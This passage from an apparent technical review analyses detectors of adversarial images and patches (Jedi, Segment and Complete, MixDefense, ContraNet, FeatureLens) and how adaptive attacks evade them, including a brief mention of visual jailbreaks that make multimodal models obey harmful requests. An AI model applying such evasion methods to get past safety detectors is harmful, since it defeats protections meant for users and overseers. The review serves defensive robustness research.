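Recent tests of that question come from a different task, detecting AI-generated images. An image generator can reconstruct its own images more accurately than real photographs, so these detectors treat a low error as a sign that an image is generated. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, altered generated images to raise their error. One version of the attack pushed the autoencoder's internal representation away from that of the original image, and another directly increased the perceptual distance between the image and its reconstruction. As the L-infinity limit rose from 1/255 to 10/255, the AUROC of all three detectors fell substantially. A small, well-aimed perturbation can therefore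 change the error a great deal, which means that K in the earlier calculation can be large for these autoencoders.

An attacker trying to get past MagNet has to keep the error low instead. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this is possible too in *Fragile Reconstruction*. They attacked three detectors of AI-generated images with full knowledge of their parameters. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0%. One of the three, AEROBLADE, compares an autoencoder's reconstruction error with a threshold, and it can mistake a real photograph for a generated one only if the error falls. Because half the images in each dataset were real, the attack must have lowered the error on real images as well as raising it on generated ones to bring accuracy that close to zero.

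The target detector's accuracy fell to about 50% when the attackers had no access to it or its training data. A detector that gave every image the same label would also score 50% on these datasets, so this result does not show that an attacker can lower the error without such access.

*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) had been more favourable to diffusion reconstruction, arguing that its many steps weaken adversarial perturbations and recommending it alongside training on adversarial examples. The disagreement may partly reflect how hard such a system is to attack properly. Calculating how each pixel affects the final error normally means storing every step of the reconstruction, which takes a lot of memory. Jiang and colleagues instead used a method that recomputes the steps backwards, so they could attack the whole process as a single function.

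MagNet's reformer also has successors, now usually called adversarial purification methods. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists denoising autoencoders among the earlier purification networks and diffusion models as a natural choice today. The diffusion versions have a trade-off much like the dip in MagNet's results. Adding more noise drowns out larger perturbations, but as *NADD* (2026) explains, too much noise also removes the image's overall content, so the classifier mislabels the reconstruction.

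Some researchers detect adversarial examples without comparing pixels. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's internal layers, and its tests include attackers who know about the detector. Others have kept the pixel-based autoencoder but combined it with a second detector, such as Attack as Defense, which measures how easily an input can be attacked again.

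## Entropy-based detection of visible patches

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker can change as much as they like, so it is usually easy to see. Attackers can also print a patch and stick it on an object or wear it, so they don't need access to the image file. According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017. Their patches are universal, meaning one pattern works on many images.

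### Why a score for the whole image can miss a patch

In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, one attacker might change every value in a 50 by 50 square, about 5% of the image, by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another might change every value in the image by only 8/255.

| | Patch | Faint change everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 5% | 100% |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| L2 | 43 | 12 |
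| Average change per value | 0.025 | 0.031 |

The patch is far larger than the faint noise in L-infinity and L2, but its average change is smaller. A detector that averages absolute errors over the image could therefore give an obvious patch a lower score than faint noise. Squaring the errors before averaging gives the patch more weight. Averaging absolute errors may partly explain why MagNet's L1 reconstruction error did little better than guessing against visible patches in Kaul and colleagues' test.

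Patch detectors avoid this problem by scoring each part of the image separately.

### How Jedi finds and removes a patch

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for regions with unusually high entropy. The Shannon entropy of a region is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of its pixels that have brightness level i. If all the pixels have the same brightness, the entropy is 0 bits. Four equally common levels give 2 bits, and 256 equally common levels give 8 bits, the maximum for an ordinary greyscale image. The formula ignores where the pixels are, so a smooth gradient through all 256 levels scores as high as random noise.

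Tarchoun and colleagues compared 50 by 50 pixel pieces of adversarial patches with pieces of natural images. The mean entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher, although the two ranges overlapped slightly. They also tracked the entropy of a patch during an attack. The patch started as a plain square, but its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and ended up close to that of random noise. They argue that a universal patch must contain a lot of information because it has to fool the classifier on many images from one small area. They describe the high entropy as an empirical finding that still needs a theoretical proof.

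Jedi slides a window across the image and calculates the entropy at each position, which gives a heat map. It keeps only the positions above a threshold:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of local entropy in clean images. The defender chooses w₁ according to how much risk they will accept, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current image. Tarchoun and colleagues found that a fixed threshold did not suit outdoor scenes because they vary too much.

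As a made-up example, suppose μ is 4.5 bits, σ is 0.8 bits, and the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a threshold of 6.1 bits. If the 50 by 50 patch above has an entropy of 7.5 bits, a window inside it is well over the threshold. But the patch raises the average over all windows by only about 0.15 bits, which is small compared with the normal variation between images.

The heat map shows only roughly where the patch is. Parts of the patch may fall below the threshold, while leaves or sharp edges may rise above it. Jedi first deletes scattered spots, because natural high-entropy areas tend to be edges. It then passes the map through an autoencoder with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, which outputs a complete patch shape. Unlike MagNet's autoencoders, this one is trained on simulated masks that show the likely locations, shapes and sizes of patches.

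Finally, Jedi paints over the masked area, working inwards from the edge and filling each pixel with a weighted mix of its neighbours. The classifier then labels the repaired image. The repair only needs to remove the patch's influence, so it does not have to restore the original exactly.

### What Jedi recovers

Tarchoun and colleagues tested Jedi on two classification datasets, ImageNet and Pascal VOC, and on two sets of images showing people, CASIA (indoors) and INRIA (outdoors). For the images of people, the attacked model was an object-detection network, which draws boxes around the objects it finds. Its score is average precision, which rises when the network finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false detections.

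| Dataset and score | No attack | Patch, no defence | Patch, with Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 74.1% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Pascal VOC, accuracy | 72.2% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| CASIA, average precision | 91.5% | 39.6% | 88.2% |
| INRIA, average precision | 53.2% | 12.2% | 28.0% |

Jedi recovered about 94% of the lost score on CASIA but only 39% on INRIA. The streets and trees in INRIA images also have high entropy, which probably makes a patch harder to detect.

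The paper reports that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average. A patch counts as detected if the area shared by the mask and the patch is more than half of the area they cover together. Jedi detected 87% of patches on ImageNet, 91% on Pascal VOC and 93% on CASIA, but only 39% on INRIA. The average over all four datasets is 78%, so the reported 90% matches only the average of the first three.

It is less clear how much Jedi harms predictions on normal images. Of the ImageNet predictions that were still correct despite the patch, Jedi made 2.8% incorrect. This is low, but all those images contained a patch, so it is not a false-positive rate. The main paper does not report how often Jedi paints over part of an image that has no patch.

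In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) turned Jedi into a pure detector that raises an alarm if painting over the suspicious region changes the model's output. They tested it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images from ImageNet, with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The detector was right 89% of the time when a single patch had fooled the classifier, 83% with two patches and 80% with four. Accuracy was about 50% when the patch had failed to fool the classifier, which is unsurprising because removing a patch that has no effect seldom changes the output. Their own detector, which they were comparing with Jedi, scored about 97% in all of these tests.

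### Learning to recognise patches

Jedi relies on one fixed property of patches. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to mark which pixels belong to a patch. The network first trains on 55,000 attacked images, each containing a 100-by-100-pixel patch. It then trains on attacks against the network itself, so that it learns to resist attempts to hide a patch from it.

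The second stage, shape completion, assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few known sizes. It compares the network's mask with every possible square and covers each one that differs from the mask by at most a set fraction of the square's area. With a fraction of 0.3, for example, the final mask would still cover all of a 100 by 100 patch if the network got 3,000 pixels wrong. This guarantee holds only if the network is roughly right and the patch has the assumed shape and size. For patches of unknown shape, the defence combines the completed squares with the original mask.

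On the COCO dataset of everyday scenes, the defence did not reduce the object-detection network's mean average precision on clean images, which stayed at 49.0%. Its results under attack were also good:

| Patch size (pixels) | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware of it | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 × 75 | 19.8% | 45.7% | 43.6% |
| 100 × 100 | 14.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| 125 × 125 | 9.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |

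The adaptive attacker had full access to the defence and attacked the whole system at once. Training the marking network against attacks on itself provided most of the protection. Under adaptive attack with 100 by 100 patches, mean average precision was 18.7% without this training, 40.5% with it, and 44.0% when Liu and colleagues also added shape completion.

Both defences look weaker in a larger comparison. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against 94 types of patch, made with 13 attacks on 11 object-detection networks. It measured the average precision for detecting people in the presence of patches meant to hide them.

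| Defence | Mean average precision | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |

Jedi performed about as well as Segment and Complete but took 3.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.04. NutNet was better than both. It uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like clean image data, an idea close to MagNet's but applied to parts of an image.

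Zheng and colleagues also found that locating patches accurately is a poor guide to how well a defence works. NAPGuard had the most accurate masks but let more attacks succeed than NutNet, whose masks were only average. Jedi's localisation rates may therefore be a weaker measure of its value than its scores after repair.

### Low-entropy and natural-looking patches

An attacker who knows about Jedi could try to make a low-entropy patch. Tarchoun and colleagues tested this on Pascal VOC. Their attack periodically checked the patch's entropy. If the entropy was over the limit, the attack replaced one colour with the most similar colour already in the patch, using the replacement that reduced the success rate least. It repeated this until the patch was within the limit, then resumed the ordinary attack.

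With limits of 7 and 5 bits, some patches got past Jedi, but the attack's success rate against the undefended classifier fell from 64% to as little as 8%. Tarchoun and colleagues concluded that avoiding Jedi makes a patch useless, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one attack. Removing colours one at a time is a crude way to search, and a better method might find low-entropy patches that still work. Their explanation for high entropy also applies mainly to universal patches, because a patch made for a single image only has to work on that image.

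Byrd Victorica and colleagues found some evidence that Jedi is easier to evade than its own tests suggest. When they optimised patches to evade SpaNN, Jedi's detection rate also fell, by much more than Tarchoun and colleagues had reported for their own adaptive attacks. However, these patches were also less effective, and this version of Jedi can seldom detect a patch that doesn't change the output, so some of the drop was probably due to weaker attacks rather than better hiding.

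Attackers can also make a patch look natural, such as like a dog or a cartoon. Tarchoun and colleagues tried patches made by an image generator and reported that Jedi handled them about as well as ordinary ones, recovering up to 76% of the lost detections. They suggested that even natural-looking patches need high entropy. But the 39% localisation rate on INRIA was for patches of this kind, and an older defence that looks for sharp changes in brightness located 73% of them. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested Jedi on INRIA with a natural-looking patch, and its accuracy as a detector was 69%.

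Zheng and colleagues concluded that natural-looking patches are hard to stop because they come from a different data distribution from the patches the defences were built for. The usual explanation had been that they lack the fine, high-frequency detail that defences look for. Training on their more varied patches raised average precision by 15 percentage points, so defences that learn can at least partly adapt. Jedi's entropy test does not learn what patches look like, so more examples would mainly help its mask-completion stage.

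In their 2023 tests, Tarchoun and colleagues left natural-looking patches out of the classification experiments because their success rate never exceeded 8%. Newer attacks have largely overcome this trade-off between looking natural and fooling the classifier. The patches in *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) are nearly invisible even though they cover 14% of the image. The attack chooses a place where the classifier is sensitive and the image has enough texture to hide changes. It starts from the original pixels, changes all three colour channels of a pixel together to keep the basic colour the same, and penalises changes that people would notice.

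When 28 people compared attacked and clean images side by side, they identified the patched image only 4.2% of the time. For patches from a standard attack limited to 16/255, they identified it 94.5% of the time, even though the election security experts mentioned earlier judged noise of the same size imperceptible. Noise confined to a square may be easier to see because the pixels around it are clean.

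Dutta and Zhang made all their patches against an undefended ImageNet classifier, then added the defences. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, "toaster".

| Patch | No defence | Jedi | Segment and Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' visible patch | 99.1% | 46.8% | 2.7% |
| LaVAN, another visible patch | 100% | 50.9% | 3.8% |
| Patch limited to 16/255 | 97.8% | 68.2% | 11.6% |
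| IAP | 99.5% | 78.6% | 100% |

Without defences, the near-invisible patches were as effective as the visible ones. They got past Segment and Complete every time, even though the attack used no knowledge of it. Jedi did somewhat better against them, but it also let through about half of the visible patches. These results do not show that attackers can hide every patch without drawbacks, because Dutta and Zhang made a separate patch for each image with full access to the classifier, and they note that the attack becomes less effective as patches get smaller. Their printed patches succeeded 70% of the time on average.

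*AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for self-driving cars, lists smooth patches, irregularly shaped patches and patches that cover much of the target object as remaining problems for methods that locate patches. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing patch defences, though defences with complex or random components held up relatively well.

### Faint perturbations across the whole image

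Jedi finds almost nothing when an attacker spreads a faint change over the whole image. Suppose FGSM changes every pixel of a greyscale image by 8 levels out of 255, up or down. A choice between two changes contains at most 1 bit of information, so the entropy of any window can rise by at most 1 bit. In the earlier example, an average window would go from 4.5 bits to at most 5.5, still below the threshold of 6.1. A piece of plain sky would go from 0 bits to at most 1. Some busy windows might cross the threshold, but many of them would already be close to it in the clean image.

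Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because Jedi fills in a patch using the clean pixels around it. If it flagged the whole image, it would have no clean pixels to use. Segment and Complete has the same difficulty, since blacking out everything the attacker changed would remove the picture.

Two experiments used patches between these extremes. Liu and colleagues trained their defence on patches with no limit on the change, then tested it on fainter patches in overhead images from the xView dataset. The defence became less effective as the patches became harder to see, but it still helped. In Dutta and Zhang's results, Segment and Complete stopped most patches limited to 16/255, so a small L-infinity norm alone is not enough to defeat it. Neither experiment included a perturbation spread over the whole image, so they do not measure how well a single defence can stop both kinds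 of attack.

A few methods aim to handle both patches and whole-image perturbations. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, reports that HyperNeuron, which looks for unusually active neurons, can handle patches and universal whole-image perturbations together, but its description of the method gives no detection rates. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) tested patches against a defence that uses the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities instead of the entropy of the pixels. The defence relies on adversarial examples receiving confident wrong labels, which means low output entropy. Patches covering half of a CIFAR image did not produce this pattern, so a signal that helps against one kind of attack can be missing from the other.

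Pixel entropy can still help detect faint perturbations if the detector compares two versions of the same image. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) cites a detector by Ryu and Choi that measures how entropy changes when the image is reduced to fewer brightness levels. MixDefense instead uses noise statistics from the whole image.

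## MixDefense: a noise filter followed by a semantic check

*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) is a detection system for image classifiers with two layers. A simple noise filter in front of the classifier targets large perturbations, and a second detector behind it, ContraNet, targets small ones. The noise filter uses only the image, while ContraNet checks whether the image matches the predicted label. The system rejects an image if either layer flags it (the OR rule). Neither layer needs adversarial examples for training.

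Yang and colleagues tested the system on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

### The noise filter

Neighbouring pixels in a clean image usually have similar colours. An attack changes each pixel separately, which makes the image slightly rougher. The noise filter measures this roughness, starting with a *pseudo-saturation map* that gives each pixel one number:

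s = (Σ |x_c − m|^p)^(1/p)

The sum runs over the pixel's red, green and blue values, m is their mean, and p is 8. A grey pixel gets 0 and a vivid one gets a high value. For example, a pixel with values 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 has a mean of 0.50 and deviations of 0.10, 0 and −0.10, so s is about 0.109. With p = 8, s is always close to the largest deviation. Yang and colleagues chose 8 by experiment, after seeing that a higher p suppresses the picture's content and leaves the noise.

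Next, a linear filter replaces each value in the map with a weighted sum of that value and its neighbours. Such filters come from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. A simple one subtracts each pixel's value from that of its left neighbour.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the colour above, so the filter gives 0. An attack then changes the first by +0.03, −0.03 and −0.03, and the second by the opposite amounts. Their map values become 0.145 and 0.081, and the filter gives 0.064. If the changes are a tenth as large, the filter gives 0.0065.

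Finally, the detector sorts the filtered values into a histogram and calculates the *noise-level score*:

score = (1/L) Σ (Hᵢ − μ)²

Here L is the number of bins, Hᵢ is the number of pixels in bin i, and μ is the average number of pixels per bin. The table shows made-up histograms for an image of 100 pixels. Each histogram has five bins of width 0.05, with the middle bin centred on zero.

| | Pixels in each bin | Score |
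|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2, 8, 80, 8, 2 | 907 |
| Small perturbation | 2, 9, 78, 9, 2 | 851 |
| Large perturbation | 12, 22, 32, 22, 12 | 56 |

The score falls as noise increases, despite its name. A clean image's histogram has one tall bar around zero, so its counts vary a lot, while noise spreads the pixels out and makes the bars more even. A small perturbation barely changes the histogram because a pixel moves to another bin only if its value was already close to the edge of its bin. The drop from 907 to 851 that results would probably be smaller than the ordinary differences between clean images.

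Yang and colleagues set the threshold by adding random noise to training images and choosing a value that would not flag the clean ones. The first layer should therefore cause very few false positives, but it will miss any perturbation that leaves an image no rougher than the roughest clean images. The method must use something besides the formula for MNIST, because the formula would give every greyscale pixel a value of 0.

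### The semantic check

ContraNet rebuilds an image using the label the classifier predicted for it, then measures how much the copy differs from the original. An encoder network compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and a generator network turns these numbers and the label into a new image. The generator trains on clean images with their correct labels, so it learns to draw an object of the given class. If the classifier mistakes an altered stop sign for a 30 km/h speed-limit sign, the generator draws something like a speed-limit sign, and the copy doesn't resemble the input.

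This works only if the generator uses the label, and it might not, because the encoder's numbers might contain enough information to rebuild the stop sign without it. Yang and colleagues therefore feed the label into every layer of the generator, where it changes the average and spread of the layer's signals. During training, another network (the discriminator) learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, using the label as well as the image, which pushes the generator towards images that fit their labels.

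Even with the right label, the copy is never exact, so ordinary pixel distances are a poor test. ContraNet instead learns a distance from sets of three images: a clean image, a copy made with the correct label, and a copy made with a wrong one. Training reduces

max(d₊ − d₋ + g, 0)

where d₊ is the distance from the clean image to the correct copy, d₋ is its distance to the wrong copy, and g is the gap that the training demands. If g is 1, d₊ is 0.4 and d₋ is 0.9, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once d₋ is at least 1.4. In use, ContraNet rejects any input whose distance from its copy is above a threshold.

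Unlike detectors that measure the margin, ContraNet receives the predicted label but not the classifier's scores, so raising κ does not directly help an attacker evade it. However, ContraNet suits small perturbations, because a large one can damage the image so much that its content no longer clearly contradicts the label, or can make it look like the wrong class.

### Results against attackers unaware of MixDefense

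The noise filter was at least 97% accurate on equal numbers of clean and attacked images once the perturbation was large enough, but the paper gives the thresholds inconsistently. One passage puts them at 0.07 in L2 and 7 in L-infinity, while the next subsection swaps the two numbers. The second version is more likely to be right because the paper's other L-infinity tests use a pixel scale of 0 to 1, on which a change of 7 is impossible. An L2 distortion of 0.07 is also less than half the mean that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an unprotected CIFAR-10 network. Some doubt remains because the paper also discusses the whole system's results at L2 limits of 0.07 and 0.1.

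If the L-infinity threshold is 0.07, or about 18/255, it is more than twice the 8/255 limit that many tests use. At 8/255, the noise filter would then contribute little, and ContraNet would provide nearly all the protection.

ContraNet's accuracy was at least 85% for L-infinity perturbations between 0.01 and 0.07, where the noise filter did poorly, and averaged above 90% for L2 perturbations between 0.5 and 7. On an even mix of clean and attacked images, 85% accuracy means that the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to 30%, as they would if ContraNet flagged 5% of clean images and missed 25% of attacked ones. ContraNet did worst on MNIST at very small distortions. Yang and colleagues thought too few attacks might have succeeded there to give stable results.

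With both layers active, MixDefense's accuracy stayed fairly steady across attacks and distortion sizes. The comparison used FGSM and its L2 version, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, with one fixed threshold per dataset. MagNet and feature squeezing, which compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, varied much more. MagNet matched MixDefense on MNIST at larger distortions and beat it against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 at L2 limits above 0.1, but stopped only about 75% of BIM attacks at the same distortion. The two layers seem to complement each other against attackers who don't account for them.

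They also reduce accuracy on clean images:

| Dataset | Classifier alone | With MixDefense |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 90.3% |
| GTSRB | 97.8% | 96.8% |

Yang and colleagues say these figures are on par with the originals. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the share of clean images that the system misclassifies or rejects rose from 5.7% to 9.7%. They criticise a classifier trained on adversarial examples for losing 7.2 points on the same dataset, so a loss of 4 points also matters. Some of the rejected images would have been misclassified anyway, so rejecting them may be an improvement.

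### Why a missing gradient is weak evidence

Yang and colleagues also claimed that both layers resist adaptive attacks because an attacker has no gradient to follow. The gradient shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect a score, so it doesn't help when the score changes in jumps. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves histogram counts and predicted labels unchanged.

But a defence without a usable gradient can still have many inputs that fool it, and the attacker only needs another way to find them. For the noise filter, they could use a smooth version of the histogram, in which each pixel counts partly towards two neighbouring bins. ContraNet is even easier to adapt to. The attacker picks the wrong label in advance and feeds it to the generator as a constant, which removes the jump between labels. The remaining steps, from the image through the encoder and generator to the learned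 distance, are ordinary neural networks with gradients. An attacker could also try many small changes and see which ones help, without calculating any gradient.

A year later, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* that attackers can easily get around defences that make gradients hard to use, by approximating the gradients or querying the model.

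Yang and colleagues' 2021 test of adaptive attacks covered only ContraNet and only GTSRB. They reasoned that if ContraNet, as the last layer, resists an attack, so does the whole system. This is correct for an OR rule, but their attack was too weak to show that ContraNet is resistant. They used one-step FGSM, with L-infinity limits from 0.01 to 0.10, to try to make the generator's copy look like the altered input. The copies still looked like the class given by the wrong label. In a second test, they changed the encoder's numbers directly, which a real attacker could not do, and the copies again followed the label. They called this the strongest possible attack on ContraNet.

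Both tests relied on examples of generated images rather than detection rates. Neither targeted the learned distance, which ContraNet uses to decide whether to reject an image. An attacker only needs a copy that the distance network scores as close enough, even if it looks wrong to a person.

Resisting a one-step attack is weak evidence that a detector is secure. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) describes another detector that includes an image generator. With full access to that detector, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded but the one-step attack FGSM failed, so testing only FGSM would have made the detector look secure.

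The noise filter has a weakness. If an attacker adds the same amount to a pixel's red, green and blue values, the mean rises by that amount too, and the pseudo-saturation does not change. For example, changing 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 still gives 0.109. A perturbation made only of such changes, however large, would leave the noise-level score unchanged as long as all values stay between 0 and 1. The attacker could choose only one number per pixel instead of three, so fooling the classifier might take more distortion. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

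### ContraNet against stronger attacks

The 2022 paper tests a modified ContraNet on its own, without the noise filter. It adds PGD examples to the training data for the learned distance and introduces two further checks that can reject an image. One compares the input and its copy using a fixed formula for visual similarity, and the other tests whether the copy looks realistic.

This version stopped between 87% and 91% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when attackers were unaware of it, at a false-positive rate of 5% and with most attacks limited to 8/255. It stopped at least 97% on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 results were sensitive to the threshold, falling to between 74% and 82% at 3% false positives, even though the AUROC was about 0.98 for the attacks Yang and colleagues plotted.

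The three checks worked at different distortion sizes. The learned distance detected over 90% of PGD examples between 0.03 and 0.07 in L-infinity but did much worse above 0.1. The realism check helped between 0.1 and 0.2. The visual-similarity formula was useful only for very large distortions, and only when Yang and colleagues allowed 8% false positives instead of 5%. At that rate, it detected about 40% of attacks at 0.2 and 80% at 0.5.

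The adaptive attacks were much stronger than those of 2021. The most effective was Orthogonal-PGD, which was designed to attack a classifier and a detector together. Progress against one can undo progress against the other, so the attack either targets one at a time or removes the part of each step that interferes with fooling the other. Yang and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many attacks failed with ContraNet at a 5% false positive rate.

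| Classifier | Part of ContraNet attacked | Limit 0.01 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All parts | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| Ordinary | Learned distance only | 79.3% | 38.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Learned distance only | 93.7% | 89.8% |

PGD examples at 8/255 failed 90.6% of the time when the attacker was unaware of ContraNet, but less than half as often when the attacker used knowledge of it. The attack worked best when it targeted only the learned distance, which the 2021 tests did not target.

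Although the attacker succeeded 62% of the time, the detector did much better than several others, which stopped none of the attacks under the same conditions. But the result contradicts the earlier claim that an adaptive attack would be extremely difficult, and a better attack could only lower the 38.1%. The modified version also has more checks than the original 2021 ContraNet, which would probably have done worse.

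Adding the noise filter back would not necessarily close the gap. The limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, is less than half the filter's likely threshold. One of the detectors that stopped no attacks at 8/255 also uses steganalysis features, and the MixDefense paper cites it as an earlier use of such filters. It stopped 1.2% of attacks at a limit of 0.01. That detector differs from the noise filter, but its failure suggests that detectors based on image statistics may do poorly when the attacker knows which statistics they use.

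The 89.8% in the last row of the table is much better than the other results, but it is probably too high. That row's classifier was trained on adversarial examples, which makes it harder to fool even without a detector. However, the same classifier with ContraNet stopped only 85.0% of AutoAttack examples, which did not target ContraNet. An adaptive attacker can always use an attack that ignores the detector, so an adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as AutoAttack. The adaptive result should therefore be no higher than 85.0%, unless the two tests used different thresholds.

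That figure has since appeared in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which compares detectors under adaptive attack and lists ContraNet at 93.7% and 89.8% for the two limits. These numbers match the row for the adversarially trained classifier, so they appear to be copied from the 2022 paper rather than measured in an independent attack. The comparison does not mention that classifier, so a reader could easily conclude that ContraNet does this well by itself.

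Yang and colleagues also argue that evading ContraNet defeats the attacker's purpose, because the altered image has to look like its false label. Their pictures support this at large distortions, where a car gradually takes on features of a horse or a bird. But this argument cannot easily explain the attacks that succeed at 8/255, a limit that researchers chose partly because changes that small should not alter what a picture shows. A study with human observers could determine how many of the successful examples still look like their original class.

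ContraNet also depends on classes that look different. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and changing the label from one breed to another may hardly change the copy. Yang and colleagues consider such errors less serious. On an easier version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, ContraNet stopped 92% to 96% of attacks that did not target it.

### Are standard benchmark perturbations already easy to detect?

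The noise filter needed large perturbations partly because it was not trained on attacks. Detectors trained on adversarial examples can find smaller perturbations. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) used such detectors to question RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers that mainly uses AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They argued that these perturbations are unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all of them.

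Their detector uses the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Smooth areas consist mostly of long waves, while short waves capture fine detail and noise. The detector records the strength of each wave, and a standard classifier uses these strengths to separate clean from attacked images. An earlier paper by the same group, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), found that AutoAttack changes the strengths systematically, although the pixels show no obvious pattern.

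Here are the CIFAR-10 results for a detector that uses only the image. The last column is calculated from the published miss rates and F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Attack | Fools the classifier | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 99.7% | 16% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94% | 90% | 28% |
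| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56% | 74% | 38% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% | 57% | 56% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 47% | 42% |

The detector caught every AutoAttack example at 8/255, but it also flagged about one clean image in twelve. At smaller perturbation limits, it missed more attacks and raised more false alarms. Against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, it was hardly better than guessing, since it flagged clean images almost as often as attacked ones. Both attacks make minimal changes to an image, which leaves much less for a large-distortion detector to find.

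Giving the detector access to the classifier's internal layers helped it detect faint AutoAttack perturbations. On ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, this version caught 94% of AutoAttack examples at 1/255, while flagging about 16% of clean images. It still did no better than guessing against DeepFool. Detection therefore depends on the type of attack as well as the size of the distortion. Lorenz and colleagues also found that FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack became easier to detect in larger images, so results on CIFAR-10 may understate how detectable these attacks would be in practice.

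Each of these detectors was tested on the same attack it was trained on, and none was tested against an adaptive attacker. The results show that AutoAttack leaves clear traces when it isn't designed to evade detection, but not that every attack within 8/255 must leave them. The 8/255 limit also allows every smaller perturbation, including many of the DeepFool examples that the detector could not recognise. A classifier that is robust at 8/255 would resist these smaller perturbations too.

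The benchmark also has a different purpose, since *RobustBench* (2020) aims to measure how well a classifier itself withstands attack. It uses AutoAttack as a consistent test and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks in case that test is too easy. An attack can be useful for this even if a separate detector would catch it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, repeats the criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect but still reports AutoAttack results because the benchmark is widely used. The criticism matters more for papers on detectors, because AutoAttack at 8/255 is easy to detect and a test limited to it gives little idea of how a detector handles small perturbations.

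### FeatureLens

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a newer detector from a different group than MixDefense, suggests that image statistics can recognise attacks other than those in the training data. It describes each image with 51 numbers. Nine summarise the image's wave frequencies, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes, two measure edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier with between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters then decides whether the image is adversarial.

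When FeatureLens was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9%. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet pictures. When it was tested on an attack it hadn't been trained on, accuracy ranged from about 86% (trained on Carlini-Wagner, tested on DAmageNet) to 99.6%. With decision trees as the final classifier, the average was about 95%.

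These results are much better than those of Lorenz and colleagues, particularly for Carlini-Wagner, where FeatureLens reached 99.7% and the Fourier detector was close to guessing. The extra features may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because frequency measurements were among the most influential features in FeatureLens too. The attacks may have used different settings and produced larger perturbations. The clean and attacked images may also have been processed differently, such as by resizing or compression, and a detector could learn to recognise that difference instead of the attack. The paper is inconsistent about DAmageNet, which it says was used only for testing, although it reports results for detectors trained on it.

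The paper also argues mathematically that clean and adversarial images are separable. The proof shows that a boundary can be drawn between the features of one clean image and those of its altered version, which is true of any two different points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and the proof does not show that one exists.

Like the noise filter, FeatureLens detects large perturbations better than small ones. Its developers tested it on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a model that handles pictures and text obey harmful requests. Accuracy was 86.8% when perturbations were limited to 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. The smallest of these limits is twice the standard 8/255. The main experiments do not include an attacker who tries to keep the detector's 51 features normal, although an attack could optimise many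 of these features directly because they are smooth functions of the pixels.

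## Attack as Defense combined with an autoencoder

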